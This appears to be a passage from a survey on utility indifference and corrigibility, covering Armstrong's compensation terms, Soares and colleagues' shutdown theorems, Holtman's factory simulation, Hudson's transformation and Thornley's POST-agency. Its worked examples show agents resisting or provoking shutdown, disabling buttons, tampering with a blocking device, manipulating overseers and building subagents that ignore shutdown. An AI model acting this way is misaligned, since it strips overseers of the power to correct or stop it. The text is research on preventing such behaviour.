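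*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effective disbelief and explains it with a coin toss. Someone who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent without that belief will do the same if it receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it bet, because its bet then affects its reward only if the coin lands tails.

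The substitution can also be reversed, so that each not-X world gets the utility of its X-twin. The agent is still indifferent to whether the signal gets through, but it now acts as if every shutdown succeeds. For the factory agent, leaving the button alone is then worth 2 whether or not the device blocks the signal. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the agent disables it.

Armstrong also suggested using the method in an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might word its answers to manipulate the people who read them. If a random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer before anyone reads it, the designers can assign the same utility to worlds where people read the answer as to worlds where they do not. The oracle then gains nothing from its effect on readers, even though they almost always see its answers.

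Indifference gives an agent no reason to protect its off switch. Armstrong noted that the agent might dismantle the switch if it needed the raw materials, so designers would have to add other measures. The method also covers only one way of shutting the agent down. A reader pointed out online that the AI in the detonator story would still avoid alarming the guard, who might have another way to stop it, such as calling the power plant. Armstrong replied that the explosives might still help, for example if the AI dealt with the other countermeasures first, which would give people time.

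### Correcting utilities cell by cell

A second construction adjusts whole groups of worlds and may be easier to carry out. It divides the worlds into cells. In the 2010 version, two worlds belong to the same cell if they have the same history up to X. Within each cell S, the agent compares its expectation of u if X happens with its expectation if X does not happen, and adds the difference to the X-worlds:

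u′(w) = u(w) − E(u|S, X) + E(u|S, not-X) if X happens in w

u′(w) = u(w) if X does not happen in w

The amount added, called the compensation term, is the same throughout a cell, so it doesn't change the ranking of the X-worlds in that cell. If a cell contains only one X-world and its twin, the formula reduces to the twin substitution.

Each world must be in the same cell as its twin. Any evidence that the agent could get before X must not change the relative probabilities of the worlds inside a cell, though it may change the probability of the cell as a whole.

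An example from the online discussion shows why the second condition matters. An AI values its own destruction at 0 if there is no backup of its code and at 2 if there is one. It values survival at 2 either way, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists.

| World | Old utility | Corrected with one cell | Corrected with two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed, no backup | 0 | 1 | 2 |
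| Destroyed, backup exists | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Survives, no backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Survives, backup exists | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With all four worlds in one cell, the average is 1 for destruction and 2 for survival, so the correction adds 1 to both destruction worlds. This makes the AI indifferent at first. But if it learns that there is no backup, destruction is worth only 1 even after the correction, while survival is worth 2, so the AI has a reason to resist destruction. Separate cells for "backup" and "no backup" prevent this, because news about the backup only changes how likely each cell is.

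The proof that the agent is indifferent takes one line. In any cell S,

E(u′|S, X) = E(u|S, X) − E(u|S, X) + E(u|S, not-X) = E(u|S, not-X)

The right-hand side is also E(u′|S, not-X), because the correction does not apply in the not-X worlds. X and not-X therefore have the same expected utility in every cell. No evidence can change the proportions inside a cell, so these expected utilities stay equal until X is settled. Armstrong concluded that before X the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X.

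He recommended using a quantum measurement for X, rather than an event that is merely unknown to the agent, so that the probability of X would stay constant and the agent could never find out beforehand that not-X is impossible. If it did find out, E(u|S, not-X) would become zero divided by zero.

People probably could not divide the possible worlds into the right cells themselves. Armstrong thought the AI would be much better at this, but that delegating the task to it could be dangerous. He showed that the AI can begin with coarse cells and refine its corrections when it learns to tell worlds apart, while its earlier totals for the coarse cells remain correct. This also lets people partly check the AI, which should assign the same expected utility to X and not-X for any set of cells they can recognise.

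One reader of the post thought he could exploit the correction with a lottery. A ticket wins 99 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 1, so its expected value is zero. The agent buys the ticket and arranges to die if it loses. Since it survives only if it wins, its compensation for dying seems to equal the value of a win, and the plan appears to be worth 99.

Armstrong replied that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. If the draw comes before X, the agent has already lost the lottery in both of the worlds compared, so the compensation for dying is the value of having lost and survived, −1. The plan is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, the same as not playing. The reader accepted this answer.

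An agent that can rewrite itself poses a further problem. Armstrong expected that an AI with a corrected utility function would normally replace that function only with another corrected one, but he did not think this was certain. The AI might, for example, increase the value it places on rebellion in worlds where the chance event never happens.

### Armstrong's cells and Lewis's hypotheses

Armstrong does not relate these cells to Lewis's partition, but the two differ in what an agent can influence. An agent's present acts have no influence on which dependency hypothesis is true, but they do influence which of Armstrong's cells is actual, because a history up to X includes what the agent has done by then. For example, the agent moves to a different cell by disabling the button. It cannot influence the proportions inside a cell, including the chance of X.

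Lewis also requires every option to be compatible with every dependency hypothesis, but a cell of worlds with the same history is compatible only with the acts in that history. Such a cell therefore resembles the conjunction AK of an act A and a dependency hypothesis K, where K specifies the chance X would have.

Lewis uses his partition only to choose the weights in an expected-utility sum, while Armstrong uses his to change the agent's values. Armstrong's method does not change the weights, so an agent with a corrected utility function could still be either a V-maximiser or a U-maximiser. If the cells are too coarse, Lewis's rule can turn back into V-maximising, and Armstrong's agent can lose its indifference when it learns something new.

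### From shutdown to a change of values

Armstrong later realised that the same correction could let an agent change its utility function. Suppose an agent maximises u, and its programmers may send a signal telling it to maximise v instead. As before, the signal goes to a device that almost always lets it through. Let u→v be the event that the signal gets through, and u→u the event that the device blocks it, after which no further change is allowed.

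Without compensation, the agent would compare what it expects under the two utility functions. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in *Corrigibility* (2015) for a model in which the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. If the utility of shutting down is too low, the agent will give up something else it values to make a press less likely. If the utility of shutting down is too high, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely, and might misbehave on purpose so that the programmers press the button.

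A designer cannot keep an agent indifferent to shutdown by assigning shutdown a fixed utility in advance, because the agent's prospects change as it acts. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more under its normal utility function, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown.

The agent therefore has to calculate the compensation from its own expectations when the change happens. Before the change it maximises u + k, where k is a constant left over from earlier changes. When the signal gets through, its utility becomes

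v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + k

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under v. The third adds what it would have expected under u if the device had blocked the signal. Both expectations are fixed once the change has happened, and adding a constant to a utility function does not affect what the agent prefers, so from then on it maximises v.

Suppose that k is 0, that u is expected to yield 10 if it stays in force, and that v is expected to yield 4 after the change. The agent's expected total after the change is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as before. If preventing the change would reduce its total by 1, it would expect 10 − 1 = 9, so it does not prevent it. Even if v were expected to yield 400, the total would still be 400 − 400 + 10 = 10, so the agent would not give up any utility to bring the change about either.

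The agent still has every reason to pursue v after the change. If it does better than expected and achieves 6, its total is 6 − 4 + 10 = 12.

The compensation also has to be based on the right alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which concerns agents that learn what people value by working with them, examines a naive version. When the agent reaches a state where people can shut it down, it receives whatever it would expect to get by continuing from there. Suppose this is 6, while a route that avoids that state would yield 10. Once in the state, the agent does not mind being shut down, but it would give up as much as 4 to avoid getting there. The suggested fix is to give the agent what it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

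### The theorem and its lemmas

Armstrong uses three lemmas to prove that the agent will act as a pure u-maximiser before the change and as a pure v-maximiser afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

In the first example, an agent will soon maximise either v or w and can choose which without raising or lowering u. If v is expected to yield 4 and w is expected to yield 400, the totals are 4 − 4 + 10 and 400 − 400 + 10. Both equal 10, so the agent is indifferent between v and w. The same holds if w is u itself, so the agent is also indifferent to whether it changes at all.

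According to the second lemma, an agent that knows it will soon maximise v is indifferent between present acts that affect only how much v it will achieve. If an act raises the expected v from 4 to 8, the amount subtracted also rises from 4 to 8, so the total stays at 10.

The third lemma covers the timing of acts. The agent can increase expected u by a if it acts now, or by b if it waits, but by then it will be maximising v. It acts now if a is greater than b and waits if b is greater than a. If acting now would add 3 and acting later would add 5, the agent waits. It does so even though it knows it will never carry out the later act once it maximises v, so in practice u gains neither the 3 nor the 5. The agent waits because the compensation includes the 5 it would have gained by acting later if the signal had been blocked, which is unlikely.

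Before the change, then, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(u|a, u→u)

The indifferent agent plans as if the device were certain to block the signal. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent in their three-step model likewise acts exactly like one that maximises its normal utility function and believes nobody will press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the result a seamless transition, because the agent acts as if it did not anticipate the change in its values.

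The rule also applies to a series of changes. The compensation at each change keeps the agent's expected total the same, so at the start the agent expects the same total as it would if its first utility function never changed.

The method requires bounded utility functions, or an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility, since otherwise the expectations in the formula might be infinite. Armstrong also noted an exception for agents that deal with others, who might reward or punish an agent for having replaceable values. The agent's values are still replaceable when the signal to change them is blocked.

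The agent is indifferent only to changes that its designers have programmed it to accept, and Armstrong wanted it to keep resisting illegitimate ones. It lacks the Cake or Death agent's reason for refusing to ask about its values, but it does not want to ask either. A designer could add a preference for learning, which would disturb its indifference by an amount that Armstrong thought one could estimate precisely. The method does not address the larger problem of ensuring that the successive utility functions end up being good for people.

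### What the agent gives up

By the second lemma, the agent does not care how well it will do under v. Armstrong acknowledged the consequence, which is that it will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a slight gain now. Suppose it can use up some materials that v will need:

| Act | Expected u if unchanged | Expected v after the change | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the materials | 10 | 4 | 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 |
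| Use them up | 10.1 | −1,000 | −1,000 + 1,000 + 10.1 = 10.1 |

The agent uses them up. The loss of 1,004 doesn't affect its choice because the compensation grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that no loss after a button press outweighs even the smallest gain before it. One result is that an agent may not bother to build other systems that obey the button.

Indifference requires this, so Armstrong called it "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable one. Suppose a designer adds a tenth of the expected v to the total, so that the agent takes some care of its future. Using up the materials is then worth 10.1 − 100 = −89.9, so the agent saves them. But the agent is no longer indifferent. If it saves the materials, it expects 10.4 with the change and 10 without it, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.4 to have its values changed. If the expected v were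 negative, it would accept a loss to prevent the change.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, traces the trouble to the minus sign in front of the second utility function. It argues that an agent that recalculates the compensation over time faces a dilemma. If its present utility function doesn't account for the recalculation, the agent will disapprove of the compensation its future self uses. If the function does account for it, as in Armstrong's agent, any harm to the second function increases the compensation, and the agent acts as though only the first function mattered.

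A more recent method gives the agent a positive reason to accept changes. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice value to prevent updates in some other way. Hudson then gives the agent a new goal, which rewards each act with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not the agent does refuse. The new goal also adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

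In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. A detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose that if the agent refuses updates, going straight to the target is worth 10 and making the detour is worth 9. Suppose also that the bonus is 0.1. The best act is then to go straight to the target and accept any request, which is worth 10.1. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the agent pursues its original goal as well as before until the first update request. In an experiment with language models, describing such a goal in the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

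Armstrong's agent does not prefer accepting a change to avoiding it when it would lose nothing by avoiding it. Armstrong left this problem to additional measures, and the bonus solves it. Hudson's agent could still disrupt the update channel if it lost nothing by doing so, and Hudson therefore recommends ensuring that it would lose at least a little. Apart from accepting updates, the agent acts as it would under its original goal if it could refuse them. So it does no more than Armstrong's agent to provide what a later goal will require, unless the original goal gives it a reason to or the designer adds a further requirement.

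### Utility that depends on what did not happen

After a change of values, the agent's utility includes E(u|u→u), the value of u it would have expected if its values had not changed. This may seem to conflict with ordinary decision theory, where the value of a result depends only on what actually happens.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends a related kind of utility. A doctor might consider it worse to cause a death with an experimental drug than to fail to prevent one by withholding it. The utility of treating a patient then depends on what would have happened without the treatment. Critics had objected that such utilities violate John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility. One of these axioms, independence, requires that an agent who prefers p to q also prefer a gamble between p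 and a third option r to a gamble between q and r with the same probabilities.

Koch and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the agent has preferences over full descriptions, which give the outcome of the decision it made and the outcomes its other decisions would have had. Preferences over probability distributions of these descriptions satisfy the axioms exactly when they rank the distributions by the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

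This theorem does not directly cover Armstrong's agent. The alternatives in Koch and colleagues' descriptions are the agent's own decisions, whereas Armstrong's compensation concerns a different result of a chance event. One could relabel the alternatives, but the compensation would still be an expectation, not an outcome. Koch and colleagues find that utilities calculated from expected counterfactual outcomes can violate independence unless they are a linear function of the probabilities plus a constant.

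The cell-by-cell correction needs no new axioms. Once the designers have calculated the compensation for each cell, u′ assigns a fixed number to every world, so it is an ordinary utility function and its expectation satisfies the standard axioms.

The rule for value change is different, because E(u|a, u→u) divides by the probability of a blocked signal. If this probability is the same for every act, the division has no effect on the ranking and independence holds. If acts can change the probability, independence may fail, as in this example:

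| Option | Probability of a blocked signal | Expected u if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | 10 |
| q | 0.9 | 8 |
| r | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent prefers p, which is worth 10, to q, which is worth 8. Suppose a fair coin, which the agent does not see before the change, decides whether it gets its chosen option or r. The gamble with p is worth (0.05 × 10 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.30, or about 1.67. The gamble with q is worth (0.45 × 8 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.70, or about 5.14, so the agent now prefers it. Using a quantum event, as Armstrong recommended in 2010, prevents such reversals only if the agent also cannot influence whether its programmers send the signal.

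## Conditional or causal expectations in the compensation term

Before its values change, Armstrong's agent chooses the act that maximises E(u|a, u→u), its expectation of u given the act and a blocked signal. This is a conditional expectation, like Lewis's V(A), so an act can raise it just by changing what a blocked signal is evidence of. Armstrong's random device is meant to rule this out. Soares and colleagues' three-step shutdown model has no such device. Their agent receives compensation whenever people press the shutdown button, and until then it maximises E(u|a, no press).

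### Making a press coincide with bad news

An example that is not in any of the papers shows what can go wrong. An agent's project is equally likely to turn out good (u = 10) or bad (u = 0), and the agent cannot influence which. People press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, for reasons unrelated to the project. Before anyone knows how the project will turn out, the agent may link the button to it, so that a press occurs exactly when the project is bad. Then:

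E(u|link, no press) = 10

E(u|do not link, no press) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the agent links the button, the absence of a press shows that the project is good. The agent would therefore give up almost 5 units of utility to make the link, even though the project would fail just as often without it.

The compensation explains the gain. When a press occurs, the agent receives E(u|a, no press) in place of whatever the project was going to yield:

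| | Project good | Project bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not link | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

With the link, a bad project always triggers a press, and the agent receives compensation of 10. Without the link, half the good projects and half the bad ones end in a press, and the agent receives compensation of 5.

Following Lewis's rule would not stop the agent from linking. The agent cannot influence the columns, and linking is better in both, so a U-maximiser links just as a V-maximiser does. Lewis's ostrich declines a small good without making the evil any less likely, whereas linking does raise the agent's compensation. The choice between conditional and causal expectations therefore arises again inside the utility function, where it concerns the button rather than the act. The online post *all the indifference designs* calls the conditional version an "evidential"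 counterfactual and compares its fault to the way evidential decision theory manages the news.

The agent could do this without touching any wiring, by arranging to behave alarmingly whenever the project failed so that people pressed the button then. The first two theorems of Soares and colleagues cover manipulation in which the agent sacrifices some of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely. The example is different because the probability of a press is 0.5 whether or not the agent links the button. Soares and colleagues noted that many manipulative acts do not fit their theorems. They discussed the incentive to manage the news separately, and thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove it.

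### Setting the button from outside

The causal alternative asks what u would be if something outside the situation kept the button up. If z ranges over the ways the project may turn out, the two expectations are:

E(u|a, no press) = the sum of P(z|a, no press) × u(z) over all z

E(u|a, do(no press)) = the sum of P(z|a) × u(z) over all z

The conditional and causal expectations differ only in their weights, as V and U do. Holding the button up does not make a bad project good, so the causal expectation is 5 whether or not the agent links. If linking reduced utility by 1 unit, the agent would score linking at 9 and not linking at 5 on the conditional formula, but at 4 and 5 on the causal one.

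Making this substitution in the compensation term alone is not enough. Suppose the agent still receives plain u when there is no press, and E(u|a, do(no press)) = 5 when there is one. Linking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and not linking is worth 5. The agent still links, because it receives the value of an average project whenever a project fails. The designer must either evaluate the whole objective under do(no press) or base the compensation on the circumstances in which the press occurs. On the second approach, the agent receives compensation of 0 when a press accompanies a failed project. Linking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as not linking.

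Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate compensation from actual circumstances in this way, for an agent that changes from reward R to reward R′ at a fixed time. If h is the history just after the change, the agent receives

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

Here V*(R, h) is the most it could expect under R from that point on, and V(R′, h) is what it expects under R′ from its own policy. They also point out that, under exact compensation, an agent could delete the term C without expecting to lose anything. Subtracting slightly less than V(R′, h) would give the agent a small reason to keep the term.

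The post *indifference and compensatory rewards* uses the same difference to explain why some learning agents need no compensation. In its example, an interruption makes the agent follow another policy for a while but leaves its reward unchanged. An "off-policy" learner estimates values that do not depend on the policy it is currently following, so the two terms are equal and the compensation is zero.

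Hudson's more recent transformation also removes the incentive to link. It values each act by what would happen if the agent refused updates, and refusing to shut down would not rescue a bad project.

### When conditioning and intervening agree

Armstrong's random device allows a designer to use conditional expectations without this trouble. Suppose it blocks any signal with probability 0.001, however the project turns out. By Bayes' theorem,

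P(good|link, device blocks) = 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.001 = 0.5

so the expectation of u is 5, as it is under do(no press). In general, conditioning on an event gives the same answer as intervening to produce it if the agent cannot influence the event and nothing that affects u also affects the event.

Blocking has to be independent of the project's quality as well as rare. Suppose the agent could tamper with the device so that it blocked signals with probability 0.0019 when the project was good and 0.0001 when it was bad. The overall probability of blocking would still be 0.001, but the project would be good with probability 0.95 given a blocked signal. The conditional expectation would rise to 9.5, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 4.5 to tamper with the device.

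Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to its probability. Their theorem on effective disbelief assumes an event of this kind. If the agent gets a fixed reward c when an event Z occurs and its normal reward R otherwise, the value of an act is

c × P(Z) + P(not-Z) × E(R|a, not-Z)

If the agent can change P(Z), it may no longer rank acts as though Z were impossible, because an act can score well just by making Z more or less likely.

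However, an unriggable event is not necessarily safe to condition on. In the project example, the probability of a press is 0.5 whatever the agent does. If c = 0 and Z is a press, linking is still worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and not linking is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The agent cannot change how often a press occurs, but it can choose which worlds the press occurs in. In the chess example, the agent similarly chose which side to support after each result of the coin toss. In a comment under *the best value indifference method so far*, the post's author accepts a reader's correction that the causal counterfactual is uninfluenceable and the evidential one is not.

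Weight translation, the approach that *all the indifference designs* favours, has a similar limitation. It corrects the agent's final mixture of two reward functions so that the agent's acts cannot change the functions' average weights. Suppose the default probability of a press is 0.5 and the agent reduces it to 0.1. If no press occurs, the agent must still adopt the second reward function with probability 4/9, which keeps that function's average weight at 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. But linking the button does not change the probability of a press, so weight translation makes no correction. If the second function always yields 4, linking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and not linking is worth 4.5.

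Armstrong and O'Rourke's own causal counterfactual adds the missing condition. Let X be an event that the agent may be able to influence, such as a button press, after which it should follow reward R1 instead of R0. The designer finds two unriggable events, Y1 and Y0, such that under any policy Y1 is no more probable than X and Y0 is no more probable than not-X. The agent then receives R1 if Y1 occurs and R0 if Y0 occurs. Each event must also be independent of the reward it switches on, which rules out a button linked to the project's success.

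They illustrate this with a robot at a concert, which is supposed to give wristbands to people it judges to be adults and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans check 1% of people, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake. Half of the people are adults, and appearances are right two-thirds of the time. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because this earns it 0.99 per person, while giving them only to those who look old enough earns about 0.50.

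One solution is to reward drinks according to whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. This depends only on the customer's age, which the robot cannot influence. But people then lose some control over the robot, because taking a wristband away no longer affects the robot's reward. The causal counterfactual counts drinks only for customers whom a human has checked. The robot does not choose whom the humans check and usually cannot tell afterwards whom they checked, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

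### Planning for a button that fails

Jessica Taylor's post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) examines an agent that simulates the do-operator with a die. With a very small probability ε, the die shows *a* and a hidden mechanism holds the button up. With the same probability it shows *b* and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button responds to people as usual. The agent sees the button but not the die. It gets utility u if the die shows *a*, v if it shows *b*, and nothing in the remaining cases. If q and 1 − q are the weights of the two functions, its expected utility is

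ε × [q × E(u|do(no press)) + (1 − q) × E(v|do(press))]

In the worlds that count, nothing anyone does to the button has any effect, so the agent has no reason to press or protect it. Since the agent may end up with either utility function, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it has seen the button's state. This improves on Armstrong's original agent, which would use up everything that might be needed to pursue v for a slight gain in u.

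But Taylor describes two faults. One is that the agent bets as though people's attempts to press the button were unrelated to whether it goes down. Suppose people try with probability 0.5, and the agent is offered a bet that wins 1.5 if the button does the opposite of what they intended and loses 1 otherwise. If both utility functions value the stakes equally, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. But with ε = 0.001, the button does the opposite only once in a thousand times, so the bet's actual expected value is −0.9975.

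The other fault, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, is more dangerous. In the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, some people will have tried to press it and failed, and they may then try something else, such as bombs. Suppose people try to press with probability 0.2, and that after a failure they destroy a project worth 10. The agent then expects 8 in these worlds. If it could manipulate people beforehand into giving up after a failed attempt, losing 1 in value by doing so, it would expect 9, so it manipulates them. An agent that conditioned on the absence of a press, with a button that always worked, would have no reason to do this, because people who had not pressed the button would have no failure to respond to.

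The causal version runs into trouble because setting the button from outside doesn't change people's reasons for pressing it, much as Lewis's small miracle changes an act without changing the past before it. *All the indifference designs* finds the same fault in Armstrong's use of a blocking event, a method that compares a press that works with a press that fails. According to the post, we really want to compare people pressing the button with people choosing not to. The conditional version makes that comparison, but this gives the agent a reason to link the button to bad news. Taylor was unsure whether any indifference method could avoid the problems of the causal version.

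### The shutdown mechanism, subagents and what people know

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put the two versions into one causal model. H is the person's instruction, with H = 1 for "continue" and H = 0 for "shut down". The agent acts once before the instruction and once after it. S records whether the agent and any agents it has built really shut down. R^N is the normal reward, and R^S is a penalty of k if they do not all shut down. Before the instruction, the conditional agent maximises

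E(R^N|H = 1)

The causal agent instead chooses its whole policy to maximise

E(R^N|do(H = 1)) + E(R^S|do(H = 0))

The conditional agent gives no weight to what happens after a shutdown request when it chooses its first act. It therefore has no reason to maintain equipment that only a shutdown would use, or to avoid building subagents that ignore requests. Suppose it needs a helper. A helper with a shutdown receiver yields 9.9, one without yields 10, and k = 5:

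| | Conditional objective | Causal objective |
|---|---|---|
| Helper with a receiver | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Helper without a receiver | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Unlike the conditional agent, the causal agent includes the receiver. It would do so even if it were sure that nobody would ever ask it to shut down, because its second term is calculated on the supposition that someone does.

Carey and Everitt also use the do-operator to define obedience. An agent is obedient if it would certainly shut down if H were set to 0. A weaker condition requires only that the agent never actually ignores a request, which it could satisfy by ensuring that nobody makes one. They prove, under further assumptions, that conditional indifference guarantees the weaker condition and causal indifference guarantees obedience. The proof for conditional indifference assumes, among other things, that the agent will still be able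 to obey no matter what it did earlier, which excludes the case of the helper without a receiver. The proof for causal indifference assumes only that some obedient policy exists.

Both proofs also assume that the person is vigilant, which is Carey and Everitt's term for someone who will request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them. Neither version gives the agent a reason to make the person vigilant. Suppose an agent knows that its plan would harm the person, and that warning them would lower its score by 0.1. The causal formula sets the instruction from outside, so the warning cannot affect either term through the instruction. Its only effect is to lower the score, so the agent does not warn them.

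In their counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. The agent can manipulate the person, which increases its normal reward but may lead the person not to request a shutdown that they want. Both versions of the agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction they receive. When a person who wanted a shutdown fails to ask for it, the result is worth −4 to them. The person's expected utility over all cases is −1/4, whereas shutting down would give them 0. The do-operator removes the agent's incentive to change the instruction, but the agent still manipulates the person to increase its normal reward, and this changes the instruction as a side effect.

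Carey and Everitt propose explicitly constraining the agent to maximise its reward only over policies that keep the person vigilant, that are obedient, and that people can always interrupt without suffering a loss. These constraints guarantee the result by definition, but an agent can apply them exactly only if it knows what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could specify what is good for the person could build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations instead, such as having AI advisers debate the agent's plans and favouring acts whose effects are small or reversible.

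### Carey's games and Holtman's factory

Ryan Carey had earlier tested compensation in the small games of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). An agent learns a person's values from their instructions and must choose between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one game in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent expects 54 where the true value is −50. It then takes the risky route whatever the person tells it. This results in −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the expected result is negative.

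A shutdown button on the risky route does not help if the agent decides whether to obey, because the faulty agent is confident that shutting down would be a mistake. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe route and shut the agent down whenever it takes the risky one. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the disaster can happen again if the agent can take a detour around the button. Offering the agent a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct agent shut down, and the game is then worth nothing.

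Carey's naive compensation, based on what the agent would get by continuing from the button, worked only if the detour left the agent slightly worse off. The agent then went past the button, and the person could stop it. If the detour left the agent slightly better off, the faulty agent took the detour and the expected result was negative again. This is plausible, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts. Carey also read the detour as the agent removing its own ability to shut down, which makes the game a model of subagents without buttons.

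He had a further objection to compensation based on avoiding shutdown altogether. If an agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, its preferences don't determine which it will choose. If it lets people break the tie, it will defer to them whenever its acts could affect the chance of a shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a car factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and lobby people to press a button earlier or later. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent does not lobby, people press the button after six steps. The agent plans with a perfect model of this universe, so the results show what the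 reward function encourages rather than what a learner might discover.

Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever it had any power to delay one. With enough power, it prevented the press throughout the factory's life. If we ignore discounting, each step of lobbying uses up one petrol car, worth 2 units. Each step of delay is worth 10 units, because the factory earns 20 per step from petrol cars and 10 from electric ones. An act of lobbying that delays the press by 0.6 of a step therefore gains about 6 units.

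Holtman then varied the value of electric cars after the press, keeping the power to delay at 0.6. At values of 1.5 or less the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 or more for an earlier one. At exactly 2 it did not lobby, since it earned as much after the press as before. But designers would have to find this balance before starting the agent, and if people set the value only when they pressed the button, the agent would lobby over what value they chose instead. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent itself calculate the balancing amount at the moment of the press.

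The corrigible agent that Holtman built on this idea satisfies all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set. It shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only agents that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Holtman also proves that the agent has a reason to protect the key parts of its safety layer, whereas Armstrong's original agent had no such reason. The proofs cover a large set of universes in which no force is strong enough to break the safety layer. In the second version of the paper, Holtman mentions a later finding that an agent can provably meet all the conditions and still be less corrigible than its designers would want.

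## Lacking a preference instead of being indifferent

Armstrong's compensation and its successors make an agent value being shut down or changed exactly as much as carrying on. If both outcomes are worth 10, a bonus of 0.1 to either one decides the choice, so the compensation has to be adjusted whenever the agent's prospects change. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that lacks a preference between such outcomes, even after one of them gets the bonus.

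### Ties and gaps

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. An indifferent agent regards X and Y as equally good, so after any improvement to one of them it would always choose that one. An agent with a preferential gap would still choose at random after at least some improvements.

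Suppose someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. They always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, but they also pick at random between pistachio and mint with chips. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint. This person lacks a preference between pistachio and either kind of mint instead of being indifferent, so their preferences are incomplete. V-maximising and U-maximising both give every option a number, so an agent that follows either rule can be indifferent between two options but can't lack a preference between them.

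If the gap in an agent's preferences is wide enough, its designer doesn't have to keep two options exactly equal in value. Soares and colleagues' agent could then win the lottery without gaining a reason to resist shutdown.

### Why agents usually have a preference about shutdown

Thornley cites two theorems, one from Soares and colleagues (2015) and one from his own 2024 paper, which imply that agents will rarely lack a preference about when they are shut down. Under the theorems' conditions, an agent lacks a preference between a short life and a long life only if it values them exactly equally. If the long life then becomes any better or the short one any worse, the agent will prefer the long life and may resist shutdown. If the short life improves or the long one gets worse, the agent may seek shutdown.

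One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. Soares and colleagues' agent meets it because it maximises a utility function. An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between two options only when it is indifferent between them, and then even a slight improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it.

Another theorem from the 2024 paper shows that the agent will act on such a preference. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions:

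- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers higher chances of better results.
- Moving probability between equally good results makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

An agent that meets these conditions will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and cause the press if it prefers what it expects to get with one.

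Thorstad objects that the theorem does not account for requests. His dog would rather eat something foul off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to stop, since the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes would also prefer not to tamper with the button after a request, which violates the last condition. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions about how little agents will understand or care about what people want. That seems right, but Thornley intends his proposal for the case where training has gone wrong and the agent cares too little.

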